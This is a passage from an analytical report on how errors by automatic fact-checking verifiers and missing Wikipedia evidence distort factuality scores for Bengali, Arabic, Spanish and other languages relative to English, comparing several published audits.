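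The comparison with human ratings pools all four languages, and none of the annotators spoke Upper Sorbian, so they relied on its similarity to Czech and Slovak. A comparison between two judges, Kimi and DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, gives results by language. Kimi's average rating was 0.09 points higher than DeepSeek's for English texts and 0.20 points higher for Upper Sorbian texts. Upper Sorbian made up a quarter of the texts but 80% of the cases in which one judge gave the lowest rating and the other the highest.

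Many of these extreme disagreements were about whether a text was in the right language or was a proper sentence, which a claim verifier doesn't have to decide. Still, changing the judge made more difference in the language with the fewest resources, as it did in the Bengali biographies. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, published in October 2026, recommends validating both the judge and its prompting strategy in each language.

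## How much of the error comes from missing evidence rather than from the verifier?

Evidence can be missing because the source doesn't contain it, as with Rahima Sarkar's botany teaching, or because the search component doesn't find it, as with the passage about her prize. Better search could help only in the second case, since the first requires a fuller source.

In the audit by Vu and colleagues, missing evidence explains most of the difference in accuracy between Spanish and Bengali when verdicts are scored against whether the claim is true. The result comes from a small sample and one verifier, Gemini Pro 1.0.

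### Evidence that the search component misses

Vu and colleagues tested three search components on their machine-translated claims and Wikipedia pages. Two were neural models, which turn texts into lists of numbers and pick the passages whose numbers are closest to the claim's. The third, a keyword method called BM25, ranks passages by the words they share with the claim. Each component picked five passages per claim. Vu and colleagues treated the five passages picked by the English search component in the original FActScore study as the correct ones.

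| Language | Neural (distiluse) | Neural (paraphrase) | Keyword (BM25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 67.7 | 65.8 | 67.0 |
| French | 66.0 | 63.8 | 66.5 |
| Spanish | 66.1 | 63.8 | 66.3 |
| Russian | 66.1 | 63.2 | 62.2 |
| Chinese | 64.7 | 63.8 | 59.3 |
| Vietnamese | 65.4 | 63.4 | 67.4 |
| Arabic | 63.4 | 60.9 | 62.8 |
| Hindi | 61.5 | 61.4 | 64.7 |
| Bengali | 51.2 | 54.7 | 61.8 |

The table gives the percentage of the answer key that each component found. (An earlier preprint of the audit has a different table, without keyword search.) Another program chose the passages in the answer key, and many of them may be irrelevant to the claim, so a figure of 51% doesn't mean that half the evidence was lost. Even in English, no component found more than 68% of the key.

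The differences between languages are more informative. The neural components scored 15 and 9 points lower in Bengali than in Spanish, while keyword search scored less than 5 points lower. Keyword search did worse in Chinese than in Bengali. However, machine translation probably favours keyword search, because it makes the wording of the claims and pages more similar.

The neural components may have done badly in Bengali because they weren't trained on it. SBERT's *Pretrained Models* documentation lists more than 50 languages used to train this family of models, including the other eight in the table but not Bengali. The list also has no languages from sub-Saharan Africa, so these components will probably have similar trouble with Swahili or Yoruba.

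Two further tests show how much poor search affected Gemini Pro's verdicts on the smaller set of 32 biographies per language. In one, Vu and colleagues gave the model 20 passages per claim instead of eight. That was enough to cover many Wikipedia pages completely, since the average page had 15.5 passages in Spanish, 13.0 in Arabic and 12.8 in Bengali. Accuracy against the internet-based labels rose most in Bengali, by 8.5 points on Gemini's biographies and 10.6 points on GPT-4's. The corresponding gains were 3.0 and 4.5 points in Spanish, and 2.0 and 2.8 in Arabic.

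The other test machine-translated the text into English either before or after the search. Gemini Pro reads English in both cases, but the search component has to work in Bengali if translation comes afterwards. Translating first made Gemini Pro's Bengali verdicts 9.2 points more accurate on Gemini's biographies and 5.1 points more accurate on GPT-4's, measured against the one-page labels. In Spanish and Arabic, the order changed accuracy by less than two points.

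Both tests suggest that poor search lowered Gemini Pro's accuracy by 5 to 11 points in Bengali, and by much less in the other two languages. This loss should be the easiest to avoid with newer models, because a verifier that can read the whole page at once doesn't need a search component to choose passages from it.

### Evidence that the page doesn't contain

For the smaller set, Vu and colleagues compared the verdicts annotators reached using the native and English Wikipedias with those they reached using the whole internet. They report the results only in a plot without printed values, so readers can see which source was better but not exactly by how much.

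Spanish Wikipedia was the better source for well-known local people, and English Wikipedia was better for obscure international ones. Arabic Wikipedia was also better for well-known local people, but English Wikipedia was better for all international people. For Bengali, English Wikipedia was better for all four groups, with the largest advantage for international people.

English Wikipedia still wasn't a complete substitute for the internet. For the Bengali biographies, verdicts based on Wikipedia matched those based on the internet less often for local people than for international ones. These comparisons are rough, since 32 biographies leave only about eight per group if the groups are equal in size.

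Searching more pages of the same Wikipedia would have helped slightly in Spanish and hardly at all in Bengali. The person's page supported 60.2% of the claims in GPT-4's Bengali biographies, and annotators who could use all of Bengali Wikipedia found support for 60.6%. In Spanish, the share rose from 88.4% to 91.7%.

### Separating the source from the verifier

The human verdicts also provide a baseline for the verifier. If annotators who read a Wikipedia page disagree with the internet-based labels, the page is probably the cause. If Gemini Pro disagrees with those labels more often than the annotators do, the additional errors must come from elsewhere in the process.

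The table shows the percentage of claims for which each method matched the internet-based labels. In the last column, GPT-4 wrote background text for Gemini Pro to use alongside the Wikipedia passages.

| Language | Writer | Humans, one page | Gemini Pro, 8 passages | Gemini Pro, 20 passages | Gemini Pro, web search | Gemini Pro, GPT-4's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Gemini Pro | 91.9 | 74.3 | 77.3 | 83.2 | 84.6 |
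| Spanish | GPT-4 | 90.1 | 74.0 | 78.5 | 89.9 | 91.9 |
| Arabic | Gemini Pro | 90.8 | 77.9 | 79.9 | 80.3 | 83.6 |
| Arabic | GPT-4 | 89.7 | 78.3 | 81.1 | 86.3 | 84.6 |
| Bengali | Gemini Pro | 74.1 | 60.6 | 69.1 | 86.8 | 74.8 |
| Bengali | GPT-4 | 62.7 | 55.1 | 65.7 | 87.8 | 71.1 |

In this sample, the larger error in Bengali came mainly from the source. On biographies written by Gemini, the annotators who used one page were 17.8 points less accurate in Bengali than in Spanish, and Gemini Pro with eight passages was 13.7 points less accurate. Gemini Pro was less accurate than the annotators in both languages, but the gap was smaller in Bengali (13.5 points) than in Spanish (17.6). On GPT-4's biographies, the gap was also smaller in Bengali (7.6 points) than in Spanish (16.1).

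The gain from reading 20 passages also gives a rough estimate of the search component's share of the error. The next table divides Gemini Pro's errors with eight passages, per 100 claims, into three parts: the annotators' error rate, the improvement from reading 20 passages, and the remainder.

| Language | Writer | Page lacks the evidence | Search misses it | Remainder | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
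| Spanish | Gemini Pro | 8.1 | 3.0 | 14.6 | 25.7 |
| Spanish | GPT-4 | 9.9 | 4.5 | 11.6 | 26.0 |
| Arabic | Gemini Pro | 9.2 | 2.0 | 10.9 | 22.1 |
| Arabic | GPT-4 | 10.3 | 2.8 | 8.6 | 21.7 |
| Bengali | Gemini Pro | 25.9 | 8.5 | 5.0 | 39.4 |
| Bengali | GPT-4 | 37.3 | 10.6 | −3.0 | 44.9 |

On Gemini's biographies, missing evidence accounts for less than half of the errors in Spanish and most of them in Bengali. Some of the remaining errors come from misread passages, but others come from evidence in tables, which the annotators could see and Gemini Pro couldn't. On very long pages, even 20 passages may leave out relevant evidence.

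The negative number in the last row shows that these errors don't simply add up. With 20 passages, Gemini Pro matched the internet-based labels more often than the annotators who had the whole page did. It probably accepted some true claims without support from the page, since it can't have read the page that much better than native speakers.

Gemini Pro therefore made more mistakes of its own in Bengali than the small remainders suggest. Measured against the one-page labels, it misjudged 28% of the claims in its own Bengali biographies. These figures imply that, of every 100 claims, it accepted about seven that the page didn't support. Almost all of the seven were true, so they don't count as errors under the internet-based labels.

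An appendix to the audit gives accuracies of 89.3% and 90.4% for the annotators who used one page in Bengali, instead of 74.1% and 62.7%. The higher figures can't be right. For GPT-4's biographies, the annotators found support for 60.2% of claims on the page and 97.5% on the internet. The two sets of verdicts must therefore differ on at least 37.3% of claims, so the annotators' accuracy with one page can't be above 62.7%.

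With 32 biographies per language, a few people with nearly empty Bengali pages could account for much of the error attributed to the source. The split would also differ for a verifier like GPT-4, which relied less on the page. In languages with fewer resources than Bengali, the verifier could cause a larger share of the error. *AfrIFact* (2026), a fact-checking dataset in ten African languages and English, tests search and verification separately. Even the best neural search models it tested couldn't reliably find evidence across languages, and language models didn't verify claims robustly in the African languages.

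Few researchers have deliberately varied the evidence to see how verdicts change. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) reports that earlier work had not examined how degraded evidence affects verdicts in languages with different levels of resources. It introduces a test of this effect using claims in eight European languages.

### Evidence from the web and from another model

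In the web-search test, Gemini Pro wrote Google queries for each claim and judged the claim from the results. One Spanish claim was that the literary theorist Gayatri Chakravorty Spivak has written about translation. Her Wikipedia page had nothing on this, but the search found two of her works on the subject.

Web search raised accuracy by 26.2 points on Gemini's Bengali biographies and by 32.7 points on GPT-4's. With web search, Bengali had the highest accuracy of the three languages on Gemini's biographies and was two points below Spanish on GPT-4's. The verifier was the same model throughout, so its ability to read Bengali can't have been the main obstacle. But the comparison favours web search, because the annotators also used the internet to produce the labels.

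The accuracy figures also overstate how much web search helped the verifiers tell true claims from false ones. Annotators found support on the internet for 82.9% of the claims in Gemini's Spanish biographies, so a program that accepted every claim would have been almost as accurate as Gemini Pro with web search, which scored 83.2%. Web search increased false acceptances in all six combinations of language and writer. For Gemini's Arabic biographies, for example, they rose from 4.4 to 11.5 per 100 claims.

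Web search had mixed effects on balanced accuracy, which can be calculated from the error counts in the audit. On Gemini's biographies, it raised balanced accuracy from 75% to 85% in Bengali but lowered it from 78% to 72% in Spanish and from 80% to 75% in Arabic. On GPT-4's biographies, balanced accuracy fell in all three languages, including Bengali, although very few claims there were false. Giving Gemini Pro 20 passages instead of eight raised balanced accuracy on both sets of biographies in all three languages, by about five points in Bengali and by less than three in the other two.

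A larger source helped most where the original page was poorest, but it also had a drawback. With the whole web to search, Gemini Pro may have found more passages that appeared to support false claims. For catching false statements, a full Wikipedia page may be better than web search if the page is good.

Vu and colleagues also tried filling gaps in the evidence with GPT-4, which turned each claim into a question and wrote a short text to answer it. Gemini Pro then read this text, which nobody had checked, along with the Wikipedia passages. For the Arabic claim that Donald Trump's show *The Apprentice* began airing in 2004, GPT-4 supplied the date of the first broadcast, which was missing from the page.

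In Spanish, GPT-4's text raised accuracy slightly more than web search did. In Bengali, web search was 12 points better on Gemini's biographies and almost 17 points better on GPT-4's. GPT-4 may have had less information about the people in the Bengali set, or it may have written less useful text in Bengali. The results on GPT-4's own biographies are also partly circular, because GPT-4 was providing evidence for its own claims. An error in a biography could easily recur in the background text.

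### Article length and combined Wikipedias

To isolate the effect of the source, Shafayat and colleagues took English biographies of 157 people, with the human labels from the original FActScore study, and replaced the English Wikipedia page with a page in another language that GPT-3.5 had translated into English. The verifier, Mistral 7B combined with a statistical check on wording, therefore always worked in English, and only the source and the quality of its translation changed.

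With English Wikipedia, the average difference between the human and automatic scores was close to zero. With the French, Spanish and German pages, the automatic scores were too low, and the gap was larger still with the Bengali, Korean, Chinese and Arabic pages. Chinese is a high-resource language but falls in the same group as Bengali, which suggests that the gap depends on how much each Wikipedia covers.

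The error fell roughly linearly with article length. Length may not be the cause, because people with longer articles also tend to be more famous, and their biographies may be easier to check. English Wikipedia also had an advantage because the annotators had used it to produce the labels.

The relationship held in a second test with longer articles. For each language, Shafayat and colleagues sampled 10,000 people from Wikipedia and kept the 100 with the longest articles who also had an English page. They generated English biographies of these people and compared the scores from the two Wikipedias, without human labels. After translation into English, the Bengali articles averaged 2,772 words, close to the 2,829 in Arabic and 2,879 in Chinese, so Bengali Wikipedia can be a reasonable source for the people it covers best. Even the Swahili articles in this sample averaged only 866 words, about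 a sixth of the length of the English articles on the same people.

Combining Wikipedias gives stronger evidence that coverage matters, because it adds information without changing the verifier. With the Asian-language Wikipedias combined, the error was about 20 points, lower than with any one of them and close to the errors for Spanish, French and German. With all the European ones except English, or with all eight non-English ones, it was close to zero. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that the combined text may overlap heavily with English Wikipedia. They didn't deal with contradictions between the articles, and combining Wikipedias can't add evidence about a local politician who has one short article in one language.

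*Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi, 2024) compares more languages, but its results are harder to interpret. The researchers had six open models write biographies in 19 languages and scored the biographies against Wikipedia in the same language and in English. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages.

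| Language group | Score against native Wikipedia | Score against English Wikipedia | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 70.3 | 71.8 | 1.5 |
| High-resource | 58.5 | 69.3 | 10.8 |
| Medium-resource | 47.8 | 61.3 | 13.5 |
| Low-resource | 44.4 | 47.6 | 3.2 |

The difference in scores mixes the effect of the source with the effect of the working language, because the verifier, Mistral 7B, worked in the original language for the native comparison and in English, on translated text, for the other. If missing evidence were the only cause, we might expect the largest difference in the low-resource group, which includes Bengali, Tamil and Swahili. A difference of 3.2 points is also small, since the two English scores should be the same and still differ by 1.5 points.

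The choice of people also hides much of the coverage problem. Chataigner and colleagues included only people with a Wikipedia page in all 19 languages, 485 in total. Many of them are American, so English Wikipedia may be an unusually good source for this group.

In one check, they scored English Wikipedia summaries against themselves, so the evidence was certain to be there. The scores should have been 100% but were usually between 90% and 100%. The verifier, Mistral 7B with its search component, therefore made some errors even in English with a complete source. The same check in Bengali or Swahili would need no human labels, because every claim correctly extracted from a page has support on that page.

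## Do verifier errors make non-English scores harsher or more lenient than English ones?

In the clearest measured case, verifier errors made Bengali scores much harsher than Spanish ones. When Vu and colleagues had Gemini Pro check biographies it had written against Wikipedia passages, the Spanish biographies scored about 20 points higher than the Bengali ones, although annotators with internet access found the two sets almost equally accurate. The experiment included no English text, so it doesn't show directly that Bengali scores are harsher than English ones. A less accurate verifier doesn't always lower a score, because the direction of the error also depends on how accurate the text is.

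### From error rates to a score

Suppose that the source supports a share p of a text's claims. The verifier accepts a share s of the supported claims and a share u of the unsupported ones. Correctly accepted claims then make up p × s of all claims, and wrongly accepted ones make up (1 − p) × u. The score is their sum:

automatic score = p × s + (1 − p) × u

Subtracting the true score, p, gives the signed error:

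signed error = (1 − p) × u − p × (1 − s)

The first term is the share of all claims that are false acceptances, and the second is the share that are false rejections. In the ten-claim Sarkar example, Verifier B accepted four of the six supported claims and none of the others, so its score is 0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 0 = 40%.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls the formula the "classical misclassification relationship" and cites a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on estimating prevalence with an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses it to show that the same judge can be too lenient on one text and too harsh on another. The example is a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. The table compares this judge with one that accepts half of all answers at random.

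| True share supported | Score from Lee and colleagues' judge | Score from the guessing judge |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 87% (8 points too low) | 50% (45 too low) |
| 75% | 75% (correct) | 50% (25 too low) |
| 50% | 60% (10 too high) | 50% (correct) |
| 20% | 42% (22 too high) | 50% (30 too high) |

The error is zero when p equals u / (u + 1 − s), which is 75% for Lee and colleagues' judge. Above that point, so many claims are supported that false rejections outnumber false acceptances, and the score is too low. Below it, false acceptances are more common, and the score is too high.

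If a verifier guesses on every claim, s and u are equal, and the score is the verifier's acceptance rate, however accurate the text is. If it guesses on only some claims, every score moves toward the rate at which it accepts claims when guessing. Suppose a verifier judges every English claim correctly but guesses on 30% of Bengali claims, accepts half of those, and judges the other 70% correctly. A Bengali text that is 90% accurate then scores 78%, and one that is 30% accurate scores 36%. Guessing therefore makes Bengali texts look worse than equally accurate English ones if the texts are mostly accurate, and better if they are mostly inaccurate.

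Some older judges performed close to chance outside English. *Poly-FEVER* (2025) tested ChatGPT 3.5 on the same claims in 11 languages. Across three sets of claims, its accuracy was 66% to 74% in English, 41% to 56% in Bengali and 38% to 48% in Amharic.

By the same formula, the reported gap between two languages equals the true gap plus the difference between their signed errors. If s and u are the same in both languages, the reported gap is the true gap multiplied by s − u. Lee and colleagues' judge would then shrink a true gap of 20 points to 12, but the language with the higher true score would still score higher. If the rates differ between languages, the errors can create a gap, hide one or reverse it.

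*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on mathematics questions. Their true accuracies were only 0.3 points apart, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put them 4.6 points apart in the opposite order. The difference s − u was about 0.40 for one model's answers and 0.52 for the other's. The same arithmetic applies when the two sets of answers are in different languages.

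### Spanish, Arabic and Bengali in the audit

Vu and colleagues counted both kinds of error for Gemini Pro on the smaller set of 32 biographies per language, using the internet-based human labels. The table gives the errors per 100 claims for the biographies Gemini Pro had written itself.

| Language | Evidence | False rejections | False acceptances | Signed error | Automatic score | Human score |
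|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 8 Wikipedia passages | 22.6 | 3.0 | −20 | 63 | 83 |
| Arabic | 8 Wikipedia passages | 17.7 | 4.4 | −13 | 56 | 69 |
| Bengali | 8 Wikipedia passages | 38.8 | 0.6 | −38 | 44 | 82 |
| Spanish | Web search | 9.1 | 7.7 | −1 | 82 | 83 |
| Arabic | Web search | 8.5 | 11.5 | +3 | 72 | 69 |
| Bengali | Web search | 9.8 | 3.4 | −6 | 76 | 82 |

With Wikipedia passages, Gemini Pro was harsher in Spanish than in Arabic, although Spanish has more resources. Its acceptance rates were almost the same in both languages. It accepted 73% of supported claims in Spanish and 75% in Arabic, and 18% and 15% of unsupported ones. It was less harsh in Arabic because the Arabic biographies contained fewer true claims for it to reject. Applying the Spanish rates to the Arabic biographies gives a score about 14 points too low, close to the actual error of 13 points. The reported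 score gap between the languages was about 7 points, roughly half the true gap.

The rates themselves changed in Bengali, where Gemini Pro accepted only 53% of the supported claims and 3% of the unsupported ones, mostly because the evidence was missing. The human scores were 82.9 in Spanish and 82.0 in Bengali, so almost all of the reported gap between the two languages was verifier error. The same was true of GPT-4's biographies, which Gemini Pro scored 72.8 in Spanish and 53.0 in Bengali, while the human scores were 97.3 and 97.5.

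The size of the Spanish lead depended on who judged the claims and what they could read. The next table shows how many points Spanish led Bengali by under each method. "Passages" means that the verifier used passages from the person's page. (The audit prints slightly different human scores in different places, which explains the range in the second row.)

| Judge and evidence | Gemini's biographies | GPT-4's biographies |
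|---|---|---|
| Humans, whole internet | 1 | 0 |
| Humans, one Wikipedia page | 18 | 27–28 |
| Mistral 7B, passages | 27 | 25 |
| GPT-3.5, passages | 23 | 20 |
| Gemini Pro, 8 passages | 20 | 20 |
| Gemini Pro, 20 passages | 14 | 14 |
| Gemini Pro, passages and GPT-4's background text | 19 | 24 |
| Gemini Pro, web search | 6 | 2 |
| GPT-4, passages | 4 | 0 |

Even a perfect verifier would have put Spanish 18 to 28 points ahead if it had used only the person's Wikipedia page. When errors are judged against that page, Gemini Pro's errors widened the lead by about 2 points on the biographies it wrote itself and narrowed it by about 8 points on GPT-4's. A large gap therefore accurately reflects agreement with Wikipedia, but it is a badly misleading measure of which language gets more truthful answers.

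GPT-4's leniency brought the lead close to the internet-based result, but with less accurate Bengali texts it would have hidden a real difference.

Adding GPT-4's background text made Gemini Pro more accurate in both languages, but the Spanish lead stayed about the same or grew. Better accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee a fairer comparison. For that, the added text has to reduce the signed error more in the language where it was larger.

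The audit didn't measure how often Gemini Pro rejects true claims in English or how many true facts English pages omit, so it doesn't show whether the Bengali scores are also too harsh relative to English. English Wikipedia is the fullest edition, so a verifier that relies only on the page should reject fewer true claims in English. Such a verifier is therefore likely to score Bengali more harshly when it uses Bengali Wikipedia. We can infer little from this about a verifier like GPT-4 or one that searches the web. Both writers' biographies may also cover the same people with short Bengali pages, so the result for GPT-4's biographies isn't independent confirmation.

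### Tests that include English

The closest test with an English comparison used short answers rather than claims from biographies. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) had ten small open models answer questions in English, French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Hindi. A separate judge, M-Prometheus-14B, compared each answer with a reference answer. The researchers then rated a sample in languages they spoke natively or fluently, without seeing the judge's verdicts.

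On questions about history, geography, culture and celebrities, the share of answers the judge marked correct matched the human reviewers' share in English and Korean, but was 11.3 points too low in Chinese and 14.0 points too low in Hindi. This is direct evidence of a judge being harsher in a non-English language than in English, but each figure is based on only about 50 answers. The judge disagreed with the reviewers on about 18% of answers to these questions, and at that rate chance could produce a 14-point difference between two samples this small.

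These figures group answers by the language requested, but the models often answered in another language. When asked for English, they used it only 34% of the time. Judge outputs that the program couldn't read counted as "incorrect" and were most common when Hindi was requested, so some of the harshness in Hindi may be a formatting problem.

The same judge had the opposite effect on a multiple-choice test. It marked 66.0% of the sampled answers correct, while human reviewers marked 37.9% correct, and it accepted 47% of the answers they had marked wrong. When Yeom and colleagues scored the full test by checking the chosen option, accuracy was 19.8 points higher on English questions than on Hindi ones. Under the judge's verdicts, the difference was 3.8 points. Answers to Hindi questions were wrong more often, so accepting wrong answers raised the Hindi score more.

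The 19.8-point gap is probably overstated, because reviewers found major defects, such as fractions turned into dates, in up to 10 of the 24 Hindi items they checked but in only two of the 24 English ones. Still, anyone using the judge's scores alone would have concluded that the models handled Hindi questions almost as well as English ones.

A stronger judge on an easy task leaves much less room for such errors. *MSQA* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to decide whether an answer contained a known correct answer. In nine non-English languages, the model agreed with people on 95.5% to 100% of cases. The signed error can't exceed the share of wrong verdicts, so it was at most 4.5 points in each language's sample. But each language had only 66 or 67 cases, and matching an answer to a key is simpler than looking for support in a long page.

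### The 19-language comparison

Chataigner and colleagues reported large differences between high- and low-resource languages, using Mistral 7B as both extractor and verifier. They tested it against human labels only in English, on the biographies from the original FActScore study. They report error rates of 9% to 11% but not whether the errors raised or lowered scores. They acknowledge assuming equal performance in the other languages, "which is not accurate in practice".

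When Chataigner and colleagues checked texts against Wikipedia in the same language, the low-resource group scored 26 points below English. Verifier errors alone could produce a gap that large. In the audit by Vu and colleagues, Mistral 7B scored Spanish texts 25 to 27 points higher than Bengali texts that human raters with internet access found equally accurate. Missing information may have been a smaller problem for Chataigner and colleagues, however, because the people in their study all have pages in 19 languages.

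Their appendix allows a better test because it gives separate results for each writer. For the low-resource group (Bengali, Malay, Tamil, Swahili and Javanese), the table compares two methods. The native method scores text against native Wikipedia, and the English method scores its English translation against English Wikipedia.

| Writer | English method | Native method | Native minus English |
|---|---|---|---|
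| LLaMA-3 70B | 67.4 | 49.8 | −17.6 |
| Qwen2 72B | 57.4 | 48.7 | −8.7 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 54.3 | 46.0 | −8.3 |
| Qwen2 7B | 37.8 | 42.2 | +4.4 |
| Aya-23 8B | 28.4 | 41.7 | +13.3 |
| Aya-23 35B | 28.3 | 38.0 | +9.7 |

The native method gave lower scores to the three writers that did best under the English method and higher scores to the three that did worst. The scores span 39 points under the English method but only 12 under the native one. The spans are 20 and 10 points in the medium-resource group, and 11 and 12 in the high-resource group. We would expect this pattern if the verifier's judgments were closer to random in languages with fewer resources.

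A shorter Wikipedia could explain why LLaMA-3 70B's score fell, but it probably doesn't explain why the Aya models' scores rose. That rise might be due to other differences between the methods, such as damage to the Aya texts in translation. The native method also produced far more claims (36 per Aya 8B biography, compared with 19 under the English method), and Chataigner and colleagues' formula penalizes answers with fewer than ten claims. In most languages, the extractor also translated the claims into English without being told to, so the verifier may often have compared English claims with passages in another language.

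The native method could therefore overstate or understate the language gap, depending on the writer. LLaMA-3 70B scored 17 points lower in the low-resource group than in English under the native method, but slightly higher under the English method. For Aya 8B, the gap was 28 points under the native method and 42 under the English one. These differences partly cancel out across all six writers, so the average gaps are almost the same, at 26 points under the native method and 24 under the English one.

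The English method gives better evidence that some models really do worse in these languages, because the verifier always reads English and uses the same edition of Wikipedia. The large gap for the Aya models is also plausible, since their developers don't list any of the five low-resource languages as supported. But nobody checked the translated claims by hand, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from translation errors. The average gap under the English method also fell from 24 to 17 points when Chataigner and colleagues asked for the biographies in English instead of the target language.

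### Multi-FAct's ranking of nine languages

Shafayat and colleagues used English Wikipedia for every language and translated all the biographies into English with GPT-3.5. They concluded that English has a consistent advantage in both accuracy and the number of facts. English produced the most facts, but in their breakdown of GPT-4's biographies of national leaders, it ranks fourth for accuracy, slightly behind Swahili.

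They validated the method by translating human-labeled English biographies into the other eight languages and scoring the translations. The table reverses the sign of their errors to match our convention.

| Language | FActScore of GPT-4's biographies | Signed error in the validation |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 63.3 | +1.4 |
| German | 62.7 | +0.7 |
| Swahili | 61.9 | +1.5 |
| English | 61.5 | +1.4 |
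| French | 61.3 | +0.4 |
| Bengali | 58.2 | −2.7 |
| Arabic | 51.5 | −2.1 |
| Korean | 48.7 | −0.9 |
| Chinese | 48.7 | −4.0 |

English scores 3.3 points higher than Bengali, but the verifier errors found in validation favour English by 4.1 points, enough to account for the whole gap. Such errors could also explain about 5 of the 13 points between English and Chinese, and 2 of the 13 between English and Korean. The validation seems to have used only 44 biographies, so the error estimates are uncertain by a couple of points.

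The errors for English and Swahili are almost identical, so the validation gives no reason to think Swahili's high score is a mistake. However, the validation used careful GPT-4 translations of English text, which are probably easier to translate back than text a model wrote directly in Swahili. GPT-3.5 would raise Swahili's score only if it improved the original, for example by correcting a garbled name. Losing details or introducing mistakes would usually lower the score. English Wikipedia may also lack facts that appear only in local sources, which would make the non-English scores too low as well.

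The small validation errors also depend on false acceptances and false rejections cancelling out. Mistral 7B with retrieved passages gave scores 15 to 18 points too high in all eight non-English languages. Shafayat and colleagues then also required each claim to pass a statistical check on its wording, which brought the errors to within 3 points in that test. The biographies in the test were about 63% accurate according to human labels, and the two kinds of error won't balance on texts that are much more or less accurate than that. If the Chinese biographies were much less accurate, the method could be too lenient on them, and the real gap with English would be larger than the reported one.

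Scores for other models help separate the writing model's performance from the method's errors. In Bengali, GPT-3.5 scored 12, Claude 3 Opus 36 and GPT-4o 58. The translator, source and verifier were the same for all three, so a fixed bias against Bengali can't explain the differences. Swahili scored at least as high as English for the five OpenAI and Google models, but 8 to 11 points lower for the three Claude 3 models. This suggests that Swahili's score relative to English depends in large part on which model wrote the biographies, although the method's error rates could also vary by model.

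The survey by Doğruöz and colleagues includes a checklist for researchers, and one item asks whether they had people evaluate at least some of the data in each language. Neither of these comparisons included such evaluation for text written directly in the languages concerned.

### Higher error rates in Icelandic

*A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (Thoresen and Smart, 2026) has a similar problem, even though every question comes with a document that contains the answer. It measured how often five models added unsupported material when answering questions from Wikipedia passages. The models did so at least once in 1% to 7% of English answers, 8% to 52% of Danish answers and 18% to 60% of Icelandic answers. By contrast, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) found no apparent correlation across 30 languages between hallucination rates and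 the amount of digital text in each language.

Thoresen and Smart's judge was a small classifier that labeled each token as supported or unsupported. They trained it on correct answers and on altered versions that GPT-5 mini wrote. They report an accuracy of about 90%, but only for Danish and German and only on the same kind of artificial errors. They warn that it may flag too much correct text in lower-resource languages.

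That error would make Icelandic look worse. In English, the classifier flagged only 1% to 3% of all tokens, so it can't have flagged much correct text. In Icelandic, it flagged 15% to 36%. If most of the Icelandic answers were correct, wrongly flagging 15% of supported tokens could account for almost all of the lower figure. Native speakers could check a sample of the flagged passages to see how many are real errors.

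## Can translation, training or statistical correction repair the scores?

Translation, training and statistical correction can each repair part of the error, but none of the studies below checks the result against native labels in a language with fewer resources than Bengali. Translation into English helped weak verifiers a great deal in Bengali but made the strongest one slightly worse. Training on English examples greatly improved two small judges in Hindi. Statistical correction can remove the bias from an average score, but it needs human labels in the target language, and low-resource languages have very few.

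### Translating into English first

Shafayat and colleagues translated biographies into English with GPT-3.5 because services such as Google Translate hadn't kept a person's gender consistent throughout a text in early tests. In their validation on translated English biographies, the average error was at most 4 points in every language.

The automatic scores correlated with the human ones at 0.84 in English and Bengali, 0.83 in German, 0.82 in Arabic, 0.81 in Spanish, Swahili and Chinese, and 0.80 in French and Korean. With about 44 biographies, a measured correlation of 0.80 is consistent with a true correlation from 0.66 to 0.89, so the differences between languages could be due to chance.

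Scores for single biographies were less reliable than the averages, with errors that had a standard deviation of 13 to 14 points in every language. In English, the automatic scores varied only about half as much as the human ones, so a true difference of 20 points between two biographies would tend to show up as about 10. If averages behave the same way, the method understates real gaps between languages.

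The test text was originally in English, so these results show that most facts survive translation into Swahili and back, but not that the method works on biographies a model wrote in Swahili.

Vu and colleagues tested translation on native text, using Google Translate for both the claims and the Wikipedia pages. The table shows how many points of accuracy each verifier gained or lost on the smaller set of 32 biographies per language, measured against the internet-based labels.

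| Verifier | Spanish, Gemini's text | Spanish, GPT-4's text | Arabic, Gemini's text | Arabic, GPT-4's text | Bengali, Gemini's text | Bengali, GPT-4's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +0.3 | +2.2 | +8.2 | +7.6 | +17.7 | +17.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | +0.4 | +2.0 | +3.1 | +3.0 | +14.4 | +13.1 |
| Gemini Pro | −5.3 | −0.1 | −1.6 | −3.4 | +6.4 | +8.3 |
| GPT-4 | −1.3 | +2.7 | −1.8 | −1.3 | −2.0 | −4.5 |

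Results were similar in the main test, which used Wikipedia-based labels. Translation clearly helped GPT-3.5 and Mistral in Arabic and Bengali, and Gemini Pro in Bengali, but it lowered GPT-4's accuracy on Gemini's biographies in all three languages.

Most claims in these biographies were true, so a verifier could gain accuracy just by accepting more claims, true or false. But on Gemini's Bengali biographies, the published scores imply that Mistral's false rejections fell from about 41 to 24 per 100 claims, while its false acceptances also fell slightly, from about 4 to 3. GPT-3.5's false rejections halved and its false acceptances stayed at about 6. Some of GPT-3.5's gain probably came from easier access to its own memory, because translation raised its accuracy on these biographies from 71.5% to 80.2% even when it had no Wikipedia text.

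Translation also cut the Spanish lead over Bengali from 20–27 points to 10–13 for Mistral, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro, closer to the near tie that annotators with internet access had found. With GPT-4, the Spanish lead grew from 4 to 5 points on Gemini's biographies and from 0 to 8 on GPT-4's own.

Whether the smaller lead is an improvement depends on what the score should measure. Annotators who used only the person's page also put Spanish far ahead, and measured against their labels, translation made some Bengali scores less accurate. GPT-3.5's score for GPT-4's Bengali biographies went from 11 points too high to 23, and Mistral's went from almost correct to 14 points too high.

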